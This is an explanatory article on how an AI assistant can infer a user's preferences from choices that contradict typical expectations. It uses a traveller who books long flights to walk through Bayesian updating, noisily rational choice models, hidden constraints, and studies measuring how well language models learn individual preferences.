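# When a User's Choices Contradict What an AI Assistant Expects

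## What the conflict is and what can cause it

An AI assistant built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) brings expectations about people to every task. Most people want cheaper tickets and shorter journeys, and the text reflects that, so the assistant expects its users to want the same. This expectation usually helps, because users don't have to state the obvious, but it becomes a problem when a user's own choices contradict it.

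Suppose a traveller books trips through an AI assistant. For the first trip, the assistant finds a five-hour flight and a nine-hour flight at about the same fare and recommends the shorter one, but the traveller books the longer one. The same thing happens on the next two trips. When the assistant recommends a flight for the fourth trip, its general knowledge that people usually prefer shorter flights conflicts with this traveller's choices so far. The example is based on a task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated users, some of whom preferred longer ones, and showed the models only what the users picked.

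### Choices as evidence

A demonstration is something a user does that reveals a preference, such as a choice, an edit or a correction. A traveller who books a long flight without ever having mentioned liking them has given a demonstration. A stated preference is one the user puts into words, such as "I like long flights." With an instruction, such as "book the nine-hour one," the user tells the assistant what to do now but may not explain why. An instruction may not match the user's preference, since a traveller can order the long flight and still dislike being on it.

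Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of them as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. A spoken instruction is a choice among the things the person might have said. But the assistant often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can invalidate the inference. If the traveller's employer won't pay for the airline that flies the five-hour route, the traveller never had two flights to choose from, and three long flights in a row are no evidence that they prefer long flights.

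Assistants rely on demonstrations partly because requests leave so much out. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a household robot told to "prepare an apple", which still has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. People differ on these choices and seldom mention them, and current systems fill the gap with generic assumptions. Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard, though. On tasks about how to handle and store things, plans by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were on average 0.14 edits away from the correct plan when the model was given the user's preference, and about 6 edits away when it was given only three recorded demonstrations.

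People also cannot always put their tastes into words. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and, when showing it how, keeps clear of the laptop without ever saying "avoid electronics". The traveller may likewise have a settled habit of choosing long flights but be unable to readily explain why.

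### The basic terms

The assistant's prior is what it believes about the traveller before it has seen any choice. A language model starts with a common-sense prior, which mostly reflects what people typically want. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that without special training such models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. The assistant's posterior is what it believes after taking the evidence into account. The posterior after the first trip is the prior for the second.

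The likelihood is the probability that a user with a given preference would have made the choice the assistant observed. Someone who loves long flights would very probably book the nine-hour flight, while someone who hates them would rarely do so. The more these two probabilities differ, the more the choice shifts the assistant's belief. If the five-hour flight had sold out, both kinds of traveller would have booked the long one, and the assistant would have learned nothing about the user's preference.

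To compare possible travellers, the assistant needs a description of what each one wants. A reward function provides this by scoring options according to how much a particular user wants them, usually as a weighted sum of features such as duration, number of stops and price. The weight on duration is negative for most people but might be positive for this traveller.

People don't always choose the option they value most, so researchers usually assume a noisily rational user, who mostly chooses that option and chooses others less often the worse they are. In the version Jeon and colleagues use, a single number sets how reliable the user is. At its highest setting, one booking of the nine-hour flight rules out every reward function that scores the five-hour flight higher. The booking might have been an accident if the number is set lower. The model is convenient and very widely used, but it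 only allows for random mistakes.

### What can lie behind the longer flight

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed people a case similar to the traveller's, in which a figure on a small map takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. Observers who knew that the figure was well informed and had been to the café before found it most plausible that the figure was avoiding a tempting donut shop on the shorter route, and rated this above a liking for long walks. Observers who did not know what the figure knew leaned more towards simple preference and false beliefs (it was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know the shop had closed). Both groups saw the same path but explained it differently because of what they knew about the figure, and an assistant often knows little about its user.

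The traveller may simply like long flights, perhaps for the nine hours with a book and no phone calls. If so, the traveller is an atypical user, and the common-sense prior is wrong in this case even though it is right about most people.

The user may also have a reason the assistant cannot see. Suppose the traveller chose the nine-hour flight because it includes a long stop in the city where their daughter lives. They may dislike flying as much as anyone, but an assistant whose model of the user leaves out the daughter will wrongly infer that they like long flights. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the truth because it lacks a feature the user cares about. Hidden reasons can even make sensible people look inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a dinner guest who takes nothing when the bowl holds one last apple,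 but takes the apple when there is also an orange. The guest's choices make no sense as a preference between fruits, but they do make sense if the guest thinks it is rude to take the last piece.

The choice may also be a mistake. A slip, such as tapping the wrong line, rarely happens three times running, but a false belief can cause the same mistake repeatedly. If the traveller misreads the time zones and thinks the nine-hour flight lands before dinner, they will book it on every trip, and an assistant that allows only for random error will take the repetition for a firm preference. Evans and colleagues warn against this. In their last experiment, the walker ends up at a donut shop on two outings out of three, once after setting off towards the café. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the walker really prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 human judges agreed.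 Both figures are close to an even split, but a simple count of visits would have suggested that the walker prefers the donut shop.

The economics paper *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which people's choices are more likely to depart from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between now and later. A traveller who books a nine-hour flight just because the booking site lists it first would be an example of passive choice.

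A temporary circumstance is harder to spot, because the choice is well informed and the traveller's own. For a few months the traveller is finishing a report and wants nine hours without interruptions, but the choice loses its appeal once the report is done. Circumstances can also change within a day. In *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer at the music service Spotify recalls that more than 30% of their own listening was music to fall asleep to. It filled their weekly recommendations with quiet piano, although they wanted funk and dance music during the day.

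Lastly, the traveller may be choosing for someone else, such as a mother who likes long flights and doesn't book her own tickets. Deployed assistants already get this wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a Google feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. One of its known faults is inferring a love of heavy metal from concert tickets bought as a birthday present for a brother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) adds the example of a parent who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos from the golf course because their son plays. Google gives no figures for how often this happens. Spotify's experience suggests that choices that reveal little about a person's taste are not rare. It added a button that excludes a playlist from the record of a listener's taste, meant for sleep music, children's songs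 and shared accounts, and more than 20 million people had used it by October 2023. Those people then played about 4% more recommended music than before, but they chose to use the button, so the figure can't be generalized to all listeners.

### Three responses

On the fourth trip, the assistant can defer by acting on the preference the traveller has demonstrated, even though that preference is unlikely under its prior. It can also ask the traveller, or keep to the prior and put the five-hour flight at the top again. Keeping to the prior affects only what the assistant recommends; refusing to book the flight the traveller picks would be a much stronger step. Which option is right depends on what caused the conflict.

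| Behind the choice | Defer | Ask | Keep to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual taste | Right | Confirms the taste, at the price of an interruption | Wrong on every trip |
| Unseen reason | Right only where the reason applies | Can bring the reason out | Wrong where the reason applies, right elsewhere |
| Slip or false belief | Repeats the mistake | Can expose the mistake | Right |
| Temporary circumstance | Right until the circumstance ends | Can show whether it still holds | Wrong now, right later |
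| Choice for someone else | Right for that person's trips only | Shows who is flying | Right for the traveller's own trips |

People do not seem to want an assistant to ask every time, even though asking is never badly wrong in the table. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators in five languages chose between assistant replies in 500 dialogues. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, the annotators picked the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the evidence was ambiguous, that share fell to 8.5%, and most choices went to replies that asked for information, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options without committing to one. The annotators were judging conversations, not bookings, so the percentages may not apply to the traveller, but the pattern probably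 does.

A question also has to address what the assistant is unsure about. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, distinguishes uncertainty about a person's general preferences, about their present situation, and about who is affected. For the traveller, the corresponding questions would be "Do you generally like longer flights?", "Is there something particular about this trip?" and "Is this ticket for you?" The common-sense prior can help the assistant choose which explanations to consider. In the system Peng and colleagues built, a language model lists hidden preferences that might explain a surprising change in behaviour and gives each a probability. If no preference is clearly more likely than the others, the robot asks the user.

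Assistants can err by relying too much on a user's past preferences, as well as by expecting only what is typical. Dey and colleagues found that when the evidence about a user's preference had become ambiguous, models still mostly acted on the earlier preference in 59% of replies. Venkatachary describes a similar fault as "tunnel vision", in which a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. An assistant that learned to defer after every surprising choice would rely less on what is typical but too much on the user's past choices.

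### Taste and fact

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains choices as the joint product of preferences and beliefs, within the limits the situation sets. A preference for blueberries over strawberries is not by itself open to rational criticism, and even an unusual taste needs no correction. A belief can be false, but evidence can correct it, as a timetable corrects a mistake about an arrival time. A choice based on a false belief is misleading evidence of what the person prefers. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. Anyone who inferred his preferences from that choice alone would conclude that he would rather die than elope with her, when the reverse is true.

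An assistant has to work out what the traveller will want after reading the timetable correctly, and a record of bookings doesn't contain that. Some economists define a preference as only a pattern in what a person picks. Whatever its merits in economics, this definition is a poor one for an assistant, because it implies that the traveller's three bookings could not misrepresent the traveller's preference, even if a false belief led to them.

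The two kinds of conflict call for different responses. If the traveller thinks the nine-hour flight lands at three but it lands at seven, the assistant should say so. Going along with the error would be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please a user beyond what the evidence supports. If the traveller likes long flights, it is accurate to agree that the long flight suits them. Pointing out that most people prefer short flights wouldn't correct any mistake, because the assistant's expectation only described other people's preferences. When the assistant can't tell which conflict it is in, it can state the arrival time and let the traveller choose again. If the traveller still chooses the long flight, that particular misunderstanding didn't drive the first choice.

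Many preferences combine taste with factual belief. Under Hausman's model, a man's preference for a side dish of mouse droppings over carrots is not open to criticism unless he also prefers being healthy. If a traveller picks long flights because he believes they reduce jet lag, the assistant can dispute that belief without disputing his taste.

People can also be wrong about what they like. Someone who has never sat through nine hours in economy class can only guess how it will feel, and Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. But tastes still differ from facts in who holds the evidence. The assistant can look up the arrival time in a timetable, while it can learn how the ninth hour feels only from the traveller.

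## How to weigh a prior against a few choices

The assistant started out believing that people generally want the shorter flight, but by the fourth trip it has seen three bookings of the nine-hour one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the size of the shift from two numbers: how common a taste for long flights is, and how reliably people book the kind of flight they prefer. The second number is harder to justify and causes most of the difficulty.

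### The odds calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of travellers prefer long flights, the rest prefer short ones, and both groups book the kind they prefer 80% of the time.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

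*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed choice if the traveller prefers long flights, divided by its probability if they prefer short ones. For a long booking, it is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4, so each long booking multiplies the odds by 4. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 4 to 19 after the first trip, 16 to 19 after the second, 64 to 19 after the third and 256 to 19 after the fourth. As probabilities, the odds after each trip are about 17%, 46%, 77% and 93%.

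So two surprising bookings leave the assistant roughly undecided, and a third makes it more likely than not that the user likes long flights. Even then, the assistant should put the probability of a long booking on the fourth trip at only about 66%, because someone who likes long flights still sometimes books a short one. A short booking would divide the odds by four, canceling the effect of one long booking.

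The result depends heavily on the assumption that users pick their preferred type 80% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the assistant needs eight long bookings, instead of three, to pass 50%. Lowering the prior to 0.1% has a smaller effect, because the prior enters the calculation only once, while the likelihood ratio enters with every booking. With that prior and the original 80%, five bookings are enough.

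The ratio also depends on the other options. If the nine-hour flight had been far cheaper than the five-hour one, many people who dislike long flights would have booked it too. If half of them and 90% of people who like long flights would have booked it, the booking multiplies the odds that the user likes long flights by only 1.8.

Evidence can't change a prior of exactly zero, since four times zero is still zero. No designer would deliberately rule out a taste for long flights, but an assistant in effect gives a zero prior to every explanation its model leaves out. The calculation above leaves out the possibilities that the user has a daughter in the layover city or an employer who won't pay for the other airline. However many bookings the assistant sees, it can only divide its belief between the two explanations in its model.

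### Choosing among many flights

Booking sites list more than two flights, and some differ by hours while others differ by minutes. The usual model of a noisily rational user handles this with the softmax formula:

*P(option i) = exp(β × rᵢ) / [exp(β × r₁) + exp(β × r₂) + … + exp(β × rₙ)]*

Here rᵢ is the score the user's reward function gives option i, and β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula both to demonstrations and to comparisons between two options. With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on β times the difference between their scores. For the 80% above, that product is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

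Under the formula, some choices are stronger evidence than others. Suppose each extra hour shifts the scaled score by 0.35, upwards for people who like long flights and downwards for everyone else. The four-hour gap between the traveller's flights then gives the earlier figure of 80%. If a traveller accepts eight extra hours at the same fare, the odds that they like long flights are multiplied by 16, as much as from two of the earlier bookings. Accepting an extra half hour multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the site offers flights of five, seven and nine hours, people who like long flights book them about 14%, 29% and 57% of the time, and the other type has the same percentages in reverse. Both types book the seven-hour flight equally often, so that booking gives no information about the traveller's type.

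*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight-booking game in which the user's reward function weighs eight features of each flight, so one choice can have several explanations. A user who picks an expensive JetBlue flight may like the airline, or may like expensive flights. If the user asks for "the JetBlue flight", the wording suggests that the airline matters to them, and they may still prefer cheap flights when all else is equal. A system that used the wording as evidence about preferences was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than systems that used it only to identify the flight.

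*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. The two fields reached the same formula by different routes. In the economists' version, each option has a score that the observer can model plus a private extra that only the chooser knows, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If the private extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer sees exactly the softmax probabilities. The chooser makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the observer can't see the private extras. An early Bayesian method in computer science treats the same randomness as error by the chooser.

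The user may have had a private reason for the booking, or it may have been a lapse. Both readings give a single booking the same probability, so the assistant cannot tell from the booking which one is right. But it should respect a private reason and correct a lapse. Fitting a softmax to past bookings does not settle which reading is right, although the theorems about when a machine should obey an order depend on the answer.

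### Three bookings, one reason

Multiplying the odds by four for every trip is correct only if the bookings are independent of each other once the traveller's taste is fixed. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of independence over time restrictive, and say researchers make it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

If the three flights were legs of one trip, or the traveller booked them all under one travel budget, then a single decision produced all three bookings. The assistant should therefore multiply the odds by four only once, which gives a 17% probability that the traveller likes long flights, rather than 77%.

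Habit has the same effect. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by three routes and takes the longer route A four days running, although route B is the best. If the observer knows what the commuter wants, the standard softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent random error. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that people choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and are more likely to choose a better policy. After four days, their model predicts route A. In a two-player cooking game, it predicted real people's moves far more accurately than the standard model. The game did not test inferences about preferences, since the person's goal was taken as known, but the model suggests that if people repeat themselves out of habit, an observer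 learns little about their preferences from the fourth identical choice that the first had not already shown.

Even a small chance that the bookings share a cause weakens the evidence. Say there is a one-in-ten chance that the traveller decided once and then repeated the decision, and that the bookings were otherwise independent. Three long bookings then multiply the odds by about 20 instead of 64, and belief in the unusual taste reaches 51% instead of 77%. After ten long bookings in a row, belief in the taste would be lower, at about 32%. Under the 80% assumption, even people who love long flights should have booked a short one or two by then, so an unbroken run looks more like one decision copied ten times. Bookings made for different purposes, in different months and with different people paying are much better evidence, because a single reason is less likely to explain all of them.

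### A hidden constraint as a third explanation

So far the calculation has included only two explanations for a long booking, an unusual taste and a slip by someone who prefers short flights. Suppose that 5% of travellers like long flights and another 5% dislike them but face a constraint the assistant can't see, such as an employer who pays only for the airline on the longer route. Constrained travellers always book the long flight. The remaining 90% are ordinary travellers, who book it 20% of the time. The table gives rounded percentages.

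| Long bookings so far | Unusual taste (two explanations only) | Unusual taste | Hidden constraint | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 17% | 15% | 19% | 67% |
| 2 | 46% | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 31% | 60% | 9% |
| 4 | 93% | 28% | 70% | 2% |

Including the constraint as a possible explanation lowers the probability of an unusual taste after three bookings from 77% to 31%, and the probability of slips from 23% to 9%. The fourth booking lowers the probability of an unusual taste a little further, because a constrained traveller books the long flight every time and a lover of long flights only usually does. A prior of 5% for the constraint may be too high, but with a prior of 1% the constraint still reaches 23% after three bookings, with unusual taste at 59%.

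A holiday that the traveller pays for would help distinguish an unusual taste from a constraint, because the two explanations predict different bookings for it. More work trips would not help. If the traveller books another long flight for the holiday, the probability of an unusual taste rises from 31% to 64%, and if they book a short one, it drops to 10%. Asking who pays for the work trips might reveal the right explanation sooner, if the answer is worth interrupting the traveller.

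### Odd preferences or poor choosing

The holiday booking helps only because the calculation assumes that the traveller chooses sensibly on holiday. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) looked at what happens without any such assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

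A traveller who always books the longest flight might like long flights and choose well, might hate them and reliably choose what they like least, or might not care about duration and book the longest one out of habit. All three explanations fit every past booking and predict the same future bookings, so observing more of them won't show which explanation is right.

The earlier odds calculation had the same problem. The likelihood ratio was 4 because we assumed that users pick their preferred type 80% of the time. If they picked it 50% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the bookings would be worthless as evidence. If they picked it 20% of the time, the ratio would be one quarter, and every long booking would be evidence that the traveller prefers short flights. We cannot tell from the bookings which percentage is right, because three long bookings have the same 51% probability whether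 the traveller prefers long flights and picks them 80% of the time or prefers short flights and picks them only 20% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general: for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always pick a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. More surprisingly, they show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both, so that the person wants the opposite and pursues the opposite of what they want, adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible reward function from its exact reverse. Some absurd explanations, including one in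 which the person has no preferences, are about as short as any explanation can be.

The account that people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it has to contain a lot of detail about how people go wrong. For instance, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that this account is longer as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could make the reasonable account the shortest, so their result applies only to languages that meet their definition of "reasonable".

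They also give a less contrived case. Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and must call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which motive she has, but only if the observer already assumes that she then plays sensibly for whatever she wants.

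Nobody designing a booking assistant would seriously suspect that a traveller always books what they hate, but that confidence comes from background beliefs about people rather than from the bookings. Milder mismatches between bookings and preferences are common, because travellers follow habits, give in to temptation or misread timetables. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as choosing well. A language model may learn many of these assumptions from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. That would make it better at inferring preferences than a system that starts from nothing, but it would also bias the model towards the usual explanations, which are the ones most likely to be wrong about an atypical user.

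### Models with false beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues, whose maps with the vegetarian café and the donut shops appeared earlier, show how to put such assumptions into a program. They start with a walker that chooses by the softmax formula, then add two human failings.

The first is false belief. The walker acts on probabilities, such as how likely the noodle shop is to be open, and updates them on new evidence. The second is inconsistency over time. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. A "Naive" walker does not foresee such reversals, so they set off for the café by the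 shortest route, pass a donut shop and go in. A "Sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The program weighs many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise by their prior probability and by how well they predict the observed path. For the walker who ends up in the donut shop, it infers that either the noise is very high or the walker is Naive. A Naive walker must like the café more than the donuts, or they would not have headed for it, but not *much* more, or they would have walked past the shop. The lapse is therefore evidence of how strong the preference is. A model without temptation would have to attribute the single café visit in the three-outing case to noise.

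The program also gives higher scores to explanations that don't need fine-tuning. Temptation explains the paths only if the values of the café and the donuts lie in a narrow range, so when nothing is known about the walker's beliefs, it scores lower than a plain preference or a false belief. An assistant should likewise discount an elaborate story about its traveller if the story works only under very particular conditions.

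This approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only a short list of planners, which excludes a walker who seeks out what they hate. But somebody has to write the list, and any failing they leave off has a prior of zero. Evans and colleagues also had no true preferences to check their conclusions against, so they used other people's judgements. They say that finding a better standard is a priority.

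### What other assumptions cost

Most systems assume less about psychology than this and use a fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a fixed β cannot account for systematic bias, and proposes changing β so that judgements that are probably biased count for less. If the assumed model of choice is wrong, the calculation still produces a reward function, but it may not be the person's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes.

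A person's bias can help an observer infer what they want, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards they value more, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the one they prefer. An observer who knows that the person is over-optimistic can infer the preference from the direction they move.

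Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the facts, so that they can attribute the rest of the behaviour to preference. For the traveller who misreads time zones, this assumption would mistake an error for a preference. When the goal is known, beliefs can be inferred from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances. Likewise, if the traveller has said that they want to be home for dinner and then books a flight that lands at nine, the assistant has good reason to suspect a false belief.

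Choices also leave a person's preferences uncertain when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Suppose the traveller takes long flights to earn frequent-flyer points. An assistant that attributes the bookings to enjoyment alone will fit them perfectly but predict wrongly once the airline ends the scheme. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to address this problem. Researchers can fix the value of one action in advance, as in a study of serial fiction that set the value of quitting the story at zero. If they choose the wrong value, the model fits just as well, so the data can't reveal the mistake. Alternatively, they can observe the person under two sufficiently different sets of conditions, but this requires time or an experiment and still relies on the person choosing well under both.

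*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the softmax formula and requires only a limit on how badly each person chooses. For example, three secretaries might book flights for the same executive, each with a stated limit on how far their bookings fall short of the best available. The method discards every reward function under which a secretary would have done worse than their limit, so each additional secretary can only shrink the set that remains. The method's guarantee holds only if the stated limits don't exclude the true reward function. Limits that are too loose rule out very little, and the bookings alone can't show whether the limits are right.

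The traveller may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches such a person. The observer can learn which option is best under a weak assumption, that the person's average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. It can do this by guessing that the best option is whatever the person chose last. But under this assumption, no method can reliably recover how much the person likes the other options. That requires a stronger assumption, that the person chooses by the softmax formula and that their estimates of their own tastes converge on the truth. With only the weak assumption, the assistant would eventually know to book the nine-hour flight, but if that flight sold out, it would have no sound basis for choosing between seven hours and eleven.

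## How language models weigh typical preferences against a user's choices

In the simplest version of the calculation, three long bookings raise the probability that the traveller likes long flights from 5% to 77%. A language model doesn't do this calculation unless someone builds it in. It takes the bookings as text and produces a recommendation, so researchers have to test how much weight it gives to what people typically want and how much to what this traveller chose.

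### Where the common-sense prior comes from

A model's expectations about people come from two stages of training. In the first, it learns to predict text, including text by travellers who complain about long layovers, share tips on cheap fares, and rarely write that they wished a flight had lasted longer. In the second, developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward function to their judgements, and train the model to give answers that score highly.

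Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the second stage serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats, a model trained on the pooled ratings will learn to be direct. Under the softmax formula, the reward function must score the direct answer about 0.41 higher to reproduce that 60/40 split (the natural logarithm of 1.5, with β set to 1). The more strongly training then pushes the model towards the higher score, the closer the model comes to answering directly every time. Developers usually limit this push, which preserves some variety, but the pooled score still doesn't identify which users belong to the 40%.

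The losses add up across preferences, because a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style. If those three preferences each split 60/40 and were independent, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. The majority preference is still the best first guess about a stranger. The harm from relying on it depends on how readily the model adjusts when the user's choices contradict it.

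Qiu and colleagues prompted two models to predict the flight preferences of a user who had not yet booked anything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards predicting a preference for cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, though it spread its probability fairly widely. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model, mostly predicted no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. Qiu and colleagues caution that Gemma's stated predictions may not be the ones that drive its recommendations.

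### Five rounds of flight recommendations

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, each simulated user has a reward function over departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none. That makes 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which the user picked. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

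The simulated users always pick the flight that their reward function scores highest, so their choices are better evidence of what they want than a real traveller's would be. All 624 users are equally common, so as many of them like long flights as short ones. Knowing what people typically want therefore doesn't help on average, and an assistant can do well only by learning from the users' choices.

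For comparison, the researchers built an exact Bayesian assistant, which starts with all 624 users equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. They also had people play the assistant for 48 of the users. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
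| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The three smallest models learned almost nothing after the first round. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the human participants did, but it ended where the Bayesian assistant had been after a single round.

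Gemma 2 9B did no better after 30 rounds than after five. Telling it to reason step by step or describing the flights in plain numbers made little difference. Gemma was making poor use of the user's choices. A strong prior can't explain this result, because 30 error-free choices should outweigh almost any prior that doesn't rule out the user's true preferences. Gemma did not learn more even when the researchers picked sets of flights in which the user's choice would be especially revealing, although the Bayesian assistant became almost perfect on the most revealing sets.

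Part of the problem was that Gemma's recommendations evidently did not reflect everything it had inferred about the user. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and used a separate program to pick the flight that best fitted those ratings, accuracy rose to 48%. Even when they put the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt, Gemma's recommendations were right only 38% of the time. An assistant with this fault could correctly state that the traveller seems to like long flights and then recommend the five-hour one.

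In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on four types of user, with up to 50 ratings from each user. The models had to work out the user's type and predict how the user would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

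### Typical and atypical users

Gemma's recommendations were less accurate for users whose preferences were further from what it expected, a pattern hidden by the average over all 624 users. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each user's reward function was from the average one in Gemma's prior, on a scale where most users fell between 0 and 2. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for each additional unit of distance. Distance made almost no difference to the accuracy of the Bayesian assistant, which started without favouring any user's preferences.

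They also tracked both assistants' beliefs about one user whose tastes were far from Gemma's prior. Both did badly at first. The Bayesian assistant came close to the user's real preferences within a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already contradicted. The traveller who likes nine-hour flights would be in this user's position.

The researchers also asked 500 real people to state their preferences about flights and then choose among three flights in each of five rounds. This time the untrained models did well from the start, but they still did not improve from round to round. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, so the models could guess correctly without learning anything about the individual. When the researchers limited the simulated users to those with preferences that some participant had stated, Gemma's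 accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%.

A developer who tested an assistant only on a sample of ordinary users could therefore give a good score to a model that ignores users' choices. The score would be accurate as an average, and the model would serve most users fairly well. But it would serve the few with different tastes poorly, and would not improve for them as they made more bookings.

The participants' choices were also noisy, matching their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, so five of these choices could teach an assistant less than five choices by a simulated user. An assistant serving a typical person could therefore reasonably keep to its prior. But Gemma did worse than if it had kept to its prior. When the researchers scored the assistants on new flights against the participants' stated preferences, Gemma began as the most accurate and became less accurate with each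 round of evidence.

People also rely on what is typical. One simulated user strongly preferred to leave early and didn't care about price. In the third round, 60% of the people playing the assistant still recommended the cheapest flight, which left at 10 p.m.

### Evidence on newer models

The models in the flight task are old. Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 2025. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues returned to the task in October 2026, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, but used the same small models. Gemma without extra training on the task again stayed near chance. They also trained probes, which are simple statistical tools for reading a model's internal activity, to recover the beliefs that the Bayesian assistant would hold. The probes succeeded on versions of Gemma with the extra training and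 failed on the original, so the original lacked a good estimate of the user as well as making poor recommendations. These results confirm the earlier ones but don't show how a current model would do.

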